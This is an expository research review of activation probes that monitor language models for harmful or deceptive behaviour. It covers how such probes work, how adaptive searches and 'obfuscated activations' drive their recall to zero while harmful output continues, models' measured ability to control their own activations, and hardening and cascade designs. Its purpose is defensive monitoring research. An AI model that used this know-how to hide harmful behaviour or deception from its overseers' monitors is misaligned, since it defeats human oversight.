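# Hardening activation monitors against obfuscation, and what evasion costs a model in capability

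## What activation monitors are and how evasion is measured

An activation monitor reads a language model's internal states and flags signs of harmful or deceptive behaviour. Other monitors read text, which can be the user's request, the model's answer, or the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Several AI companies use activation monitors to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and safety researchers hope the same tools will one day expose a model that deceives its developers.

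Sometimes, however, a model behaves harmfully while its internal states look harmless to the monitor. Researchers call this obfuscation. They have tried to harden monitors against it in several ways, including training the monitor on known evasions and keeping part of its design secret. They have also asked whether a model must become worse at its task to evade a monitor. If so, a developer might be able to use that loss in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

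Interest in monitoring internal states comes partly from doubts about the alternatives. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Drawing on the institute's pre-release tests of frontier models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that support monitorability are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

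### From text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands long, called activations. Each layer works from the activations of the layer below it, and the model uses the last layer's activations to choose the next token.

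A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trace the simplest kind, the linear probe, to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. A linear probe takes the activation h at some layer and token and computes a score

z = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, the dot means "multiply each number by its weight and add up the results", and b is a constant. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold.

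As an invented example, an activation of only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, has a score of 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8. The sigmoid turns this into about 0.69, so the monitor flags the token if its threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9.

To find the weights, developers label examples as harmful or harmless, run the model on them, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The trained probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary and classifies everything on one side as harmful. A nonlinear probe transforms the activations before taking the weighted sum, so its boundary can curve.

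An exchange between a user and a model contains many tokens, so the monitor has to combine many scores into one verdict. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of doing this on a 70-billion-parameter model. Methods that averaged over every token, with or without extra weight on the more informative ones, did best overall. Using only the last token did consistently badly.

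Probes need little extra computation because the model already computes its activations to answer. The probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading all 46 layers of a model, with 4,096 numbers per layer, needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token to do the same job, or some 21,000 times as many.

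### Why internal states looked harder to fool

Probes are attractive because they take little compute, but many researchers also expected them to be more reliable than monitors that read a model's text. A model can phrase a harmful answer innocently or leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning. These researchers reasoned that it would still have to represent the harmful behaviour internally to carry it out. *Loop as a Bridge* (2026) states the expectation that internal representations are harder for language models to fake.

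Early evidence for this came from *Activation Monitoring*, which reported that simple probes were about as accurate as strong text classifiers and held up better under adversarial pressure, whatever level of access the attacker had. Probes can also detect problems sooner. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that, while a model was still generating its answer, probes could often detect that it was exploiting flaws in how its task was scored, even where the visible text seemed benign or ambiguous.

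More recent work suggests the advantage is smaller. *Loop as a Bridge* notes that probes often lose their edge over text monitors when the data differ even slightly from what the probes trained on. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested the advantage directly by training monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in its data. Some monitors read the activations from the original run, while others read activations from replays of the same conversation with the text paraphrased, the formatting changed or a system prompt added. The monitors with the original activations did better in every setting, but they beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC (a measure of ranking quality on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1). The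 gap was larger on cases where a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour, so the original activations do seem to contain some extra information, though it made little difference in most cases.

Activation monitors also have a theoretical limit, which *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states as a proposition. A model with fixed weights computes its activations A from the text O it has processed, so A = f(O). Any rule that sorts exchanges by their activations is therefore also a rule about the text, and an ideal reader of the full text could do at least as well. Activations may make information easier to extract, and with less compute, but they cannot add any. If activation monitors are harder to evade than text monitors, it must be because changing the activations without changing the behaviour is difficult in practice. A probe learns whatever pattern separated harmful from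 harmless in its training examples, and harmful behaviour is not guaranteed to produce that pattern.

### Thresholds and false alarms

At a given threshold, a monitor's recall is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare monitors fairly, researchers often set each one's threshold to give the same low false-positive rate, such as 1%, and report the recall.

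A low false-positive rate matters because harmful exchanges are rare. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor catches 90 of the harmful exchanges but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, and reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 840 hours. With the same recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, there would be about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in twelve would be real.

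Many papers nonetheless lead with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. Gao defines it equivalently as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) points out that the shape of the curve does not depend on how common harmful examples are. That is convenient for comparing classifiers, but it also means that the many false alarms in the example above do not lower the AUROC.

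AUROC can be high even when a monitor fails at low false-positive rates. The part of the ROC curve below a 1% false-positive rate covers one hundredth of its width, so it can contribute at most 0.01 to the area under the curve. A monitor that caught nothing in that range and everything beyond it would have an AUROC of 0.99, but it would be useless to an operator who can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 1% or less.

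Real probes can have a high AUROC and still miss many bad cases at low false positive rates. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, a linear probe for falsified statements reached an AUROC of 0.979 but caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at 2% false positives and only 18.9% at 1%. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data but caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% false positives, compared with 55% for the best language model they tried as a monitor. They concluded that such a probe could serve as a first filter, followed by a check that uses more compute, but not as a monitor that acts on users directly. In Gao's test of agents that met malicious instructions in their data, a monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 bad cases at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. Gao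 treats this result as under-supported because the test had fewer than the 40 bad cases required in advance, but missing all 38 still shows a problem at that threshold.

Holding the false-positive rate fixed is difficult because a threshold that gives 5% on one dataset may give a very different rate on another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that thresholds did not carry over between datasets, and that on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. False alarms also add up over a long task. If a monitor checks an agent ten times and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one. Lower false-positive rates also take more data to confirm. By the formula that Gao uses, a developer needs at least 59 independent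 harmless cases to set a threshold that keeps false positives to 5% with 95% confidence. A 1% rate requires 299 cases, and a 0.1% rate requires nearly 3,000.

Recall at a single threshold is noisy, because a few unusual harmless examples can move the threshold and change the recall substantially. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) therefore uses a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lower rates. This is a reasonable compromise for ranking monitors, though an operator still has to pick one threshold.

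Fixing the false-positive rate also helps in measuring evasion, because it prevents a defender from restoring a monitor's recall by lowering the threshold until nearly everything triggers an alarm. A fall in recall counts as evasion only if the model still behaves harmfully, so a test of evasion must measure that behaviour separately from the monitor's score.

### Users, training and the model itself

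Pressure to evade a monitor can come from users, training, or the model itself, and what the evader knows varies greatly among these cases.

Users who want forbidden help can reword their requests until one gets through. In an ordinary commercial service, they see only whether the system answers or refuses, not the probe's score, and they cannot change the model. But they can share results and read whatever the company has published about its defences. Someone who runs an open-weight model has an advantage because they can inspect every activation, and the probe too if its weights are public. Kramár and colleagues, whose work fed into the monitors Google runs on its Gemini models, concede that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

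Training puts pressure on a monitor when a developer uses the monitor's score as a training signal, usually with good intentions. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) belongs to a line of work that tries to make models more honest or less harmful by penalizing them when a probe detects dishonesty or harm. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer misbehaving, or by misbehaving with activations that the probe scores as harmless. Nobody here intends to evade the monitor, so the important factor is how much information about the monitor reaches the model's weights. In some set-ups the training algorithm computes exactly how each weight affects the probe's score, which gives it as much access as the best-informed human attacker. In others it receives only the score, as part of a reward. In both it changes the model itself, which no user of a commercial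 service can do.

A model that aimed to avoid detection would itself put pressure on the monitor. It normally wouldn't see the probe's weights or the score the probe gave it, but it might well know from its training data that developers use probes and roughly what they look for. Whether it could use that knowledge depends on how well it can control its own activations. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) tested 25 open-weight models and found that most have some control when instructed to use it. Scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a simple task, linear probes with a 1% false-positive rate caught only 5% to 21% of the cases in which a model was suppressing a concept.

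These results are far from showing that a model would hide on its own initiative. The concepts were innocuous ones such as bread, the models were following instructions, and larger models did not have more control. In most model families, newer versions scored lower. But when Kowalski and colleagues tracked two models through training, the models' scores rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end. No stage of training had targeted this ability, so it seems to be a by-product.

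The three sources can also combine. If a developer trained a model against a probe and the model aimed to avoid detection, the training would give it the feedback it otherwise lacks.

### Adaptive evaluation

Security researchers met a similar problem years earlier with image classifiers, which can be fooled by small changes to a picture. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed that most defences in that field had failed soon after publication, and blamed much of this on poor testing. They ask anyone who proposes a defence to first state a threat model, which describes what the adversary wants, knows and can do. Following Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule from cryptography, they say a defender should assume that the adversary completely understands how the defence works. The defence may keep a small secret such as a key, provided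 that the defender can replace it easily and the adversary cannot extract it by querying the system.

In an adaptive evaluation, the evader knows how the defence works and adjusts to it. Papers differ in how much the evader knows. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the adaptive attacker knows the defence's mechanism and decision rules and gets up to ten rounds of trial and error, but has no access to the defence's weights. The non-adaptive attacker knows nothing about the defence and uses the same material every time.

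Testing a defence only against old attacks gives little evidence that it is strong, because people developed those attacks against other defences. The attacks may fail because the new defence is strong, or equally because they do not fit it and a slightly different attack would succeed. Carlini and colleagues call success against non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient. Random testing can also miss failures that an adversary would find. By their arithmetic, a system that fails once in a billion cases has less than a 0.1% chance of failing in a million random trials, yet an adversary who searches for the failure may find it quickly.

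In a neighbouring field, defences have done much worse against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested defences against instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads. The defences that did best against fixed attacks failed in up to 50% of cases against adaptive ones. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases chosen for their vulnerability, while the fixed attacks ran on all 420.

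Activation monitors can also be evaded. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) found that under adaptive evaluation, the recall of harmfulness probes can fall from 100% to 0% while the harmful behaviour persists in 90% of attempts. Evasion did, however, make the SQL code that a model wrote less accurate. It remains unclear how much harder a better monitor can make evasion, but some probe designs the paper tested were more robust than others.

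A single successful adaptive attack refutes a claim of robustness, whereas a failed one shows only that these particular attackers, with the time and computing power they had, did not find a way to evade the monitor. When the pressure to evade comes from training, a developer can still check the result with a held-out monitor, which played no part in the training, or by refitting the probe, which means training it afresh on the changed model's activations. If the behaviour persists and a refitted probe detects it, the information was still in the activations and only the old probe failed to detect it.

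## Adversarial training of the monitor and of the model

Adversarial training means training a system on cases that an opponent has used to defeat it. A developer who relies on an activation monitor can keep the model fixed and retrain the probe on the evasions it missed, or keep the probe fixed and train the model so that harmful behaviour still produces activations the probe recognizes. Retraining the probe helps only if the number of possible evasive activations is limited, and training the model is an attempt to limit it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* covers a different case, in which the probe is refitted while the model is trained against it, so the developer's own training creates the pressure to evade the probe.

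### Retraining the probe on what it missed

Bailey and colleagues tested repeated retraining of a probe on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. In each round, an automated search looks for inputs that make the model comply with harmful requests while the current probe scores its activations as harmless. The defender then retrains the probe on the activations from this search and all earlier ones.

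Adversarial training of the monitor should work if evasive activations fill only a few regions of activation space. Each round would expose one region, the retrained probe would cover it, and after a few rounds the search would find no more evasive activations. In the extreme case, harmful behaviour would always push activations along one direction, and nobody could evade a linear probe that had learned it.

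Retraining could also fail because the probe is too limited. A linear probe has one flat boundary, so moving it to catch a new evasion may let an old one through, and this cycle could repeat indefinitely. Bailey and colleagues therefore used two probes with enough capacity to cover many evasions at once. One was a neural network with a single hidden layer of 64 units. The other was an ensemble that grew by one linear probe per round. To build each new probe, the defender subtracted the average harmless activation from the average activation of the latest evasions and used the resulting direction. The ensemble's score for an activation was its highest cosine similarity to any direction collected so far. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 (the same) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite).

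After more than 70 rounds, the retrained probe caught every earlier evasion and still missed new ones.

The probe still caught all the old evasions, so each new success must have come from an evasion it did not yet cover, and there are probably more than 70 of these. How many more depends partly on the probe. One that learned to detect only activations close to each known evasion would need far more rounds than one that learned what the evasions had in common. Bailey and colleagues saw no clear sign that the defender was making progress, but they could not rule out that a much longer run would eventually leave the attacker with no new evasions.

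In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the evasive ones moved around inside the cluster of harmless ones from round to round. If the two overlapped as much as the plot suggests, a monitor with a fixed false-positive rate could not flag that whole region without also flagging many harmless exchanges. But the plot must exaggerate the overlap, because the retrained probes did separate the known evasions from harmless activations in the full space, which has thousands of dimensions. The defender's difficulty was predicting where the next evasion would be.

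The experiment was close to a worst case for the defender because the evader had full access to the model and the probes, and the probes read only the last token of the prompt. Elsewhere in the paper, Bailey and colleagues found that probes reading the model's answer were harder to evade. In the version published in 2026, they describe their results as "nuanced" and suggest design choices that they expect to reduce the weakness without removing it.

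Retraining the probe can still be useful, because many people who try to misuse a model do so with an evasion that someone else has published. A probe that reliably catches every known evasion would stop them, though not someone who can search for a new one.

### Training on more varied text

A probe can also fail when nobody is trying to evade it, because a text differs from the examples the probe was trained on. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, measured how changes in writing style affect deception probes on Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The models share one basic architecture, which makes it easier to compare results across sizes.

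Kumar collected 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive answers to factual questions from each model. The two conditions differed only in the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), which told the model either to be honest or to give deliberately false answers. Kumar trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of each answer to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. The models then answered in eight other styles, including those of a pirate, a child and an academic, giving 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. The table gives the probes' AUROC, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B).

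| Gemma 3 model | Neutral style | Mean of eight styles | Lowest and highest style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.000 | 0.652 | 0.499 and 0.820 |
| 4B | 1.000 | 0.759 | 0.542 and 0.865 |
| 12B | 1.000 | 0.609 | 0.566 and 0.672 |
| 27B | 0.993 | 0.485 | 0.429 and 0.544 |

Instructing the largest model to write in a different style reduced its probe's performance from nearly perfect to chance. Kumar attributes this to the narrow training data. All the training answers were in a neutral style, so the probe could rely on incidental differences between the honest and the deceptive ones, and a style instruction overwrites those differences. Larger models follow such instructions more faithfully, so they overwrite more of the differences. This explanation fits the decline from 4B to 27B but not the result at 1B, where the model followed style instructions poorly, yet its probe did worse than the 4B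 model's.

Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the training data, retrained the 4B and 27B probes, and tested them on the other four styles. The mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. Kumar concludes that the collapse at 27B was entirely an artefact of the training data and that varying that data can make probes robust at both sizes.

The paper's numbers support a weaker conclusion. In the same comparison, probes trained only on neutral answers already averaged 0.916 and 0.921 on those four unseen styles. For the 27B model, Kumar had moved the probe from layer 27, where the four styles had averaged 0.485, to layer 34. About 0.44 of the improvement therefore came without style-varied training, apparently from the change of layer, and only about 0.06 came from the new data.

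That smaller gain is still worth having, because the varied data cut the share of honest–deceptive pairs that the probe ranks the wrong way round from about 8% (an AUROC of 0.92) to about 2%. Sarcasm remained the hardest of the unseen styles, with an AUROC of 0.937 for the 4B model and 0.932 for the 27B model. These averages don't show how many deceptive answers the probes would catch at a 1% false-positive rate.

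It is also doubtful that the probes were detecting deception. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had given the correct answer despite its instructions. The probes detected these examples just as well as the real falsehoods, so they may have been responding to the instruction to deceive. Probes trained on neutral false answers also failed to generalize to other kinds of deception. At 27B, such a probe had an AUROC of 0.460 on deception in role-play and 0.147 on answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. The second score is so far below 0.5 that the probe must have ranked honest answers as more deceptive most of the time. More variety in style would not obviously fix this.

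Typing errors can make a probe miss malicious prompts. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B to detect such prompts, using about 168,000 examples from 29 public datasets. Adding about three common typing errors to each test message reduced recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993. The errors pushed malicious messages below the threshold more often than they pushed harmless ones above it, and adjusting the threshold could not restore the original performance.

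Much of the damage occurred because the probe read a single token at the end of the message, near some of the typing errors. An error changes the direction of the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but within about ten tokens the effect shrinks to less than 15% of that. David and colleagues first added messages with typing errors to the training data, which left a loss of 3.7 percentage points. They did better by inserting a short fixed text after the user's message and applying the probe there, a few tokens later, which left a loss of 0.6 points.

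Averaging the activations of the last 16 tokens worked nearly as well on these messages, with a loss of 0.9 points. But when errors were spread through the text, with one in every second word, this probe lost 4.5 points, and a nonlinear probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8. Most people make far fewer errors than that. Still, a fix for one kind of disturbance may do little for another, even when the disturbance isn't adversarial.

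Kumar's styles and these typing errors test robustness to shifts in the data, not to an opponent, because nobody chose them by checking what the probe would miss or looked for new ones after the probe improved. Bailey and colleagues tested both kinds of robustness, using probes trained without any jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. At a 1% false-positive rate, their linear probes caught an average of 84% of ordinary jailbreaks when reading the prompt and 95% when reading the answer. But recall could fall to zero once the evader took the probe into account.

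### Training the model to stay visible

If there are too many evasive activations for a probe to cover, a developer can try to make the model produce fewer of them. Bailey and colleagues proposed a way to do this in the first version of their paper, in December 2024, and called it obfuscated adversarial training. The probe's boundary stays fixed, and training moves the model's harmful activations back to the side where the probe flags them. The original experiment, again on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, went as follows:

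1. The developer trains a linear probe for 1,024 steps to separate harmful from harmless exchanges, and then freezes it.
2. An automated search finds inputs that make the current model comply with harmful requests while the frozen probe scores its activations as harmless.
3. The developer updates the model so that the frozen probe classifies these cases correctly again, along with a supply of harmless ones.
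4. The developer repeats the search and the update, 2,048 times in all.

Each update reduces a combined loss,

L = L_robust + λ · L_KL

where L_robust measures the frozen probe's errors on the mixture of evasive and harmless cases. L_KL is a KL penalty, which grows as the model's outputs move away from those of a reference model, here the model before hardening. The constant λ sets how much the penalty counts. Without the penalty, training could satisfy the probe by changing the model in ways that spoil its answers. The original weights stay fixed throughout, and all the changes go into an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to them.

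Training the adapter allows more change than retraining the linear probe, which has only one weight for each number it reads. The adapter has many more weights and can change how the model represents harmful content. The search also runs again after every update, so the model trains on evasions that work against its current version, rather than a fixed list it has already learned to handle.

The frozen probe's recall against the training evasions rose as training went on. Bailey and colleagues then ran a much longer search against the finished model and compared it with the original model.

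| | Original model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Search steps | 256 | 16,384 |
| Approximate time | 10 minutes | 10 hours |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance | 95% | 35% |

Evasion took 64 times as many steps against the hardened model and succeeded less often, but the probe's recall still fell to zero. The authors expected a longer search to raise the 35% success rate, and concluded that the method makes evasion require much more computation but "does not ultimately result in a robust monitor".

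The ten hours were on a single GPU, so they would hardly deter a determined person who already had the model's weights. A user of a commercial service cannot run this kind of search, and the experiment gives little evidence about how much longer evasion would take for them.

The evasions used in training were also much weaker than those in the final test, because each search ran for only 32 steps in training, compared with up to 16,384 in the test. A longer search might have produced a stronger defence, but training would have taken more compute, since the search runs at every update. Bailey and colleagues left open whether the attacker or the defender gains as both budgets grow and as models get larger.

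Other ways of hardening a model do not necessarily help its monitor. Bailey and colleagues also tested models trained with two earlier methods, both designed to prevent harmful answers rather than to help probes detect them. Circuit breakers scramble a model's activations when a request is harmful, so it cannot answer coherently. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to behave safely even when its activations are disturbed. Attacks could still evade monitors on both models. On the circuit-breaker model, even jailbreaks that were not designed to evade the monitors got past many of them, although probes applied to the model's answers still detected them. Bailey and colleagues suggest that circuit breakers contain a kind of built-in harmfulness detector, and that activations that evade it tend to evade external monitors too. If so, circuit breakers and a probe used together may not fail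 independently.

A later analysis of smaller models, the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2, offers some clues about why obfuscated adversarial training fails. Each model had an adapter trained by this method and six frozen linear probes at different layers. In both models, the trained updates pushed activations largely along the direction that the probes measure. The cosine similarity between the updates' main direction and the probe's was 0.59 to 0.66 in the 1B model and 0.76 to 0.78 in the 3B model. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions almost always have a cosine similarity near 0, so the alignment is unlikely to be a coincidence.

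The aligned part of the updates helped the monitor. With the shortest search tested, the probes caught about 22% of cases in the 1B model and 62% in the 3B model, at thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless examples. Removing the aligned part reduced these figures to about 10% and 53%. Detection also fell as the search grew longer. When the search was twice as long, the probes caught about 2% of cases in the 1B model and 35% in the 3B model. With the longest search, eight times the shortest, they caught none of the 60 cases in either model, while the answers still averaged about 0.81 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

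The signal failed differently in each model. In the 3B model, heavy pressure reduced the updates' contribution along the probe's direction to about a third of its normal level for harmful requests. In the 1B model, the contribution grew, but the model's overall shift towards harmless-looking activations was about 16 times as large. The updates therefore had to stay active and be strong enough to outweigh changes elsewhere in the model, as well as align with the probe.

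This is thin evidence for general claims about the method. The analysis covered only one trained model of each size, so the differences between them may be due to chance in a single training run, and all the tests used the same 20 harmful requests. It also had no matched control, such as the same model with an ordinarily trained adapter, so it cannot establish whether obfuscated adversarial training caused the alignment, or how much sooner the probes would have failed without it.

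## Ensembles across layers and nonlinear monitors at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The probes that Bailey and colleagues retrained for more than 70 rounds read a single token, and no other kind of monitor checked their outputs. A developer can instead give a monitor more to read, or pair it with a second monitor that works differently. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both published designs of this sort in January 2026. Anthropic combined a linear probe on every layer with a separate language model. Google DeepMind built nonlinear probes that read one layer of Gemini and can handle prompts of up to a million tokens. Both designs are meant to catch people who misuse a commercial service.

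### Anthropic's all-layer probe

Anthropic uses monitors called Constitutional Classifiers to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It trains them on synthetic conversations generated from a written list of rules, its "constitution". The previous version classified the user's request and the model's answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an exchange classifier, a fine-tuned language model that evaluates both together. Red-teamers, people paid to try to break a system, found fewer ways past it, but it used 50% more compute. The probe was part of the effort to reduce the compute needed.

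A simple linear probe reads the activation at one layer. Anthropic's probe places the activations of all L layers end to end and takes one weighted sum of the whole list. At token t its score is

z_t = w_1 · h_1 + w_2 · h_2 + … + w_L · h_L + b

where h_1 is the activation at the first layer, w_1 holds the weights for that layer, and so on. This amounts to one linear probe per layer, with all the weights fitted together and the scores added up. Weak signs of harm in several layers can therefore trigger an alarm that no single layer would.

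Such a probe is awkward to train because it has to score every token, so that it can stop a harmful answer midway, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless question and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would label the shared opening harmful in one and harmless in the other, pushing the probe towards a probability of 50% there.

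Cunningham and colleagues made two changes. They smoothed the scores by averaging each one with those of the 15 tokens before it:

s_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) / 16

If one token scores 8 after fifteen that score −2, the average is about −1.4, so a single odd word does not trigger an alarm. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

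They also weighted the training loss towards the tokens with the highest smoothed scores:

loss = Σ a_t · ℓ(y, σ(s_t)), with a_t = exp(s_t / τ) / Σ exp(s_k / τ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, and ℓ is the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The weights a_t sum to 1, and a smaller τ concentrates them on the highest scores. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

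Suppose an exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −2 and 3, which give weights of about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992. If the exchange is harmful, the weighted loss is about 0.07, whereas a plain average over the tokens would give 2.06, nearly all of it from the low scores on the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is 3.03 and the plain average only 1.06. Low scores before the harm begins therefore add little to the weighted loss, but one confident false alarm adds a lot, which suits a monitor whose first alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

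Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to extract weapons information. None of these red-teamers' attempts had been used in training. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. When the probe used all layers, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and probes on fewer layers consistently did worse. Attacks succeeded most often without smoothing or weighting. Adding either one lowered the success rate, and adding both lowered it most. A window of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. Two alternative losses, both based on the highest score so far in the exchange, also did worse.

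The final probe beat a fine-tuned language model about a third the size of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, and came close to a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason not to use it alone to refuse requests.

The attacks in this test were fixed, so the layer results show better detection but don't show greater resistance to someone who targets the probe. The layers' contributions are added together, so the total can be low even when some layers look suspicious. In the analysis of hardened Llama models described above, six linear probes at different layers still caught nothing after an evader with full access ran the longest search.

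### Escalating instead of refusing

In the complete system, the probe scores every exchange while the model is writing its answer. When the score passes a threshold, the system doesn't refuse. It sends the exchange to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The system refuses only if this combined score is also too high. A false alarm by the probe therefore uses some extra compute but does not inconvenience the user, so the probe's threshold can be low. McKenzie and colleagues had recommended probes for this kind of first stage. Anthropic's public summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, compares the second stage to a manager who takes over a difficult case.

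Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the full system flagged 0.05%, or about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags per million exchanges. If 100 in a million were harmful, as in the earlier example, and the system caught them all, 400 of the 500 flags would be false alarms. That is far fewer than the 10,000 false alarms at a 1% rate, and few enough for a service to refuse flagged exchanges automatically.

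The final system uses about one fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier, though the probe accounts for only part of the reduction. A newer classifier and a more efficient pipeline had already cut compute to about a third. Screening all traffic with a smaller language model brought the total reduction to a factor of 5.4. Replacing that smaller model with the probe, which uses almost no compute, reduced the total by roughly another factor of 8. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add about 1% to the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

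In a cascade, unlike in a pair of monitors running side by side, an exchange that the probe scores below the first threshold never reaches the classifier. If 2% of harmful exchanges fall below that threshold, the system misses at least 2% of them, however good the classifier is. Few harmful exchanges should score that low by accident when the threshold is low enough to escalate 5.5% of all traffic, but anyone who can push the probe's score below it bypasses the classifier as well.

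### When two monitors miss the same cases

Pairing monitors helps only to the extent that they miss different cases. Suppose that each of two monitors misses 10% of harmful exchanges and that an alarm from either one counts. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the misses have a correlation ρ, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that the monitors miss exactly the same cases, the share that both miss is

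p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

With p = 0.1, a correlation of 0.2 gives 2.8%, nearly three times the 1% for independent monitors. A correlation of 1 gives 10%, which makes the second monitor useless.

Different language models' errors can be highly correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked three strong models from different companies which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At that correlation, the two monitors in the example would jointly miss 6% of harmful exchanges instead of 1%. The 6% figure is only an illustration, because judging answers is a different task from detecting misuse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in other settings that models often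 agree when both are wrong, and do so more often when they are accurate or share characteristics such as a base model.

False alarms also limit the gain. If each monitor flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and an alarm from either counts, the pair flags up to 0.2%. The rate is lower if they tend to flag the same harmless exchanges, so independence between the monitors reduces misses but increases false alarms. To bring the total back to 0.1%, the developer has to raise both thresholds, which makes each monitor miss more harmful exchanges.

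Anthropic's system averages the two monitors' scores instead of counting alarms. A high score from one monitor can therefore outweigh a score slightly below the threshold from the other, but a score barely above the threshold counts for little when the other is low. For example, suppose either monitor alone would flag an exchange at a score of 4, and the equal-weight average has the same threshold. Scores of 7 and 3 average 5, so the system flags the exchange. Scores of 4.5 and −3 average 0.75, so the system does not flag the exchange, even though one monitor alone would have.

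On the red-team exchanges, a substantially smaller share of attacks succeeded against the probe and the Haiku classifier combined than against either one alone. Combining the two language-model classifiers helped only modestly. To explain the difference, Cunningham and colleagues compared Spearman rank correlations, which measure how similarly two classifiers rank the same cases by suspiciousness. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two language-model classifiers. They conclude that the probe uses signals that the language-model classifiers do not, although all three learned from the same kind of data.

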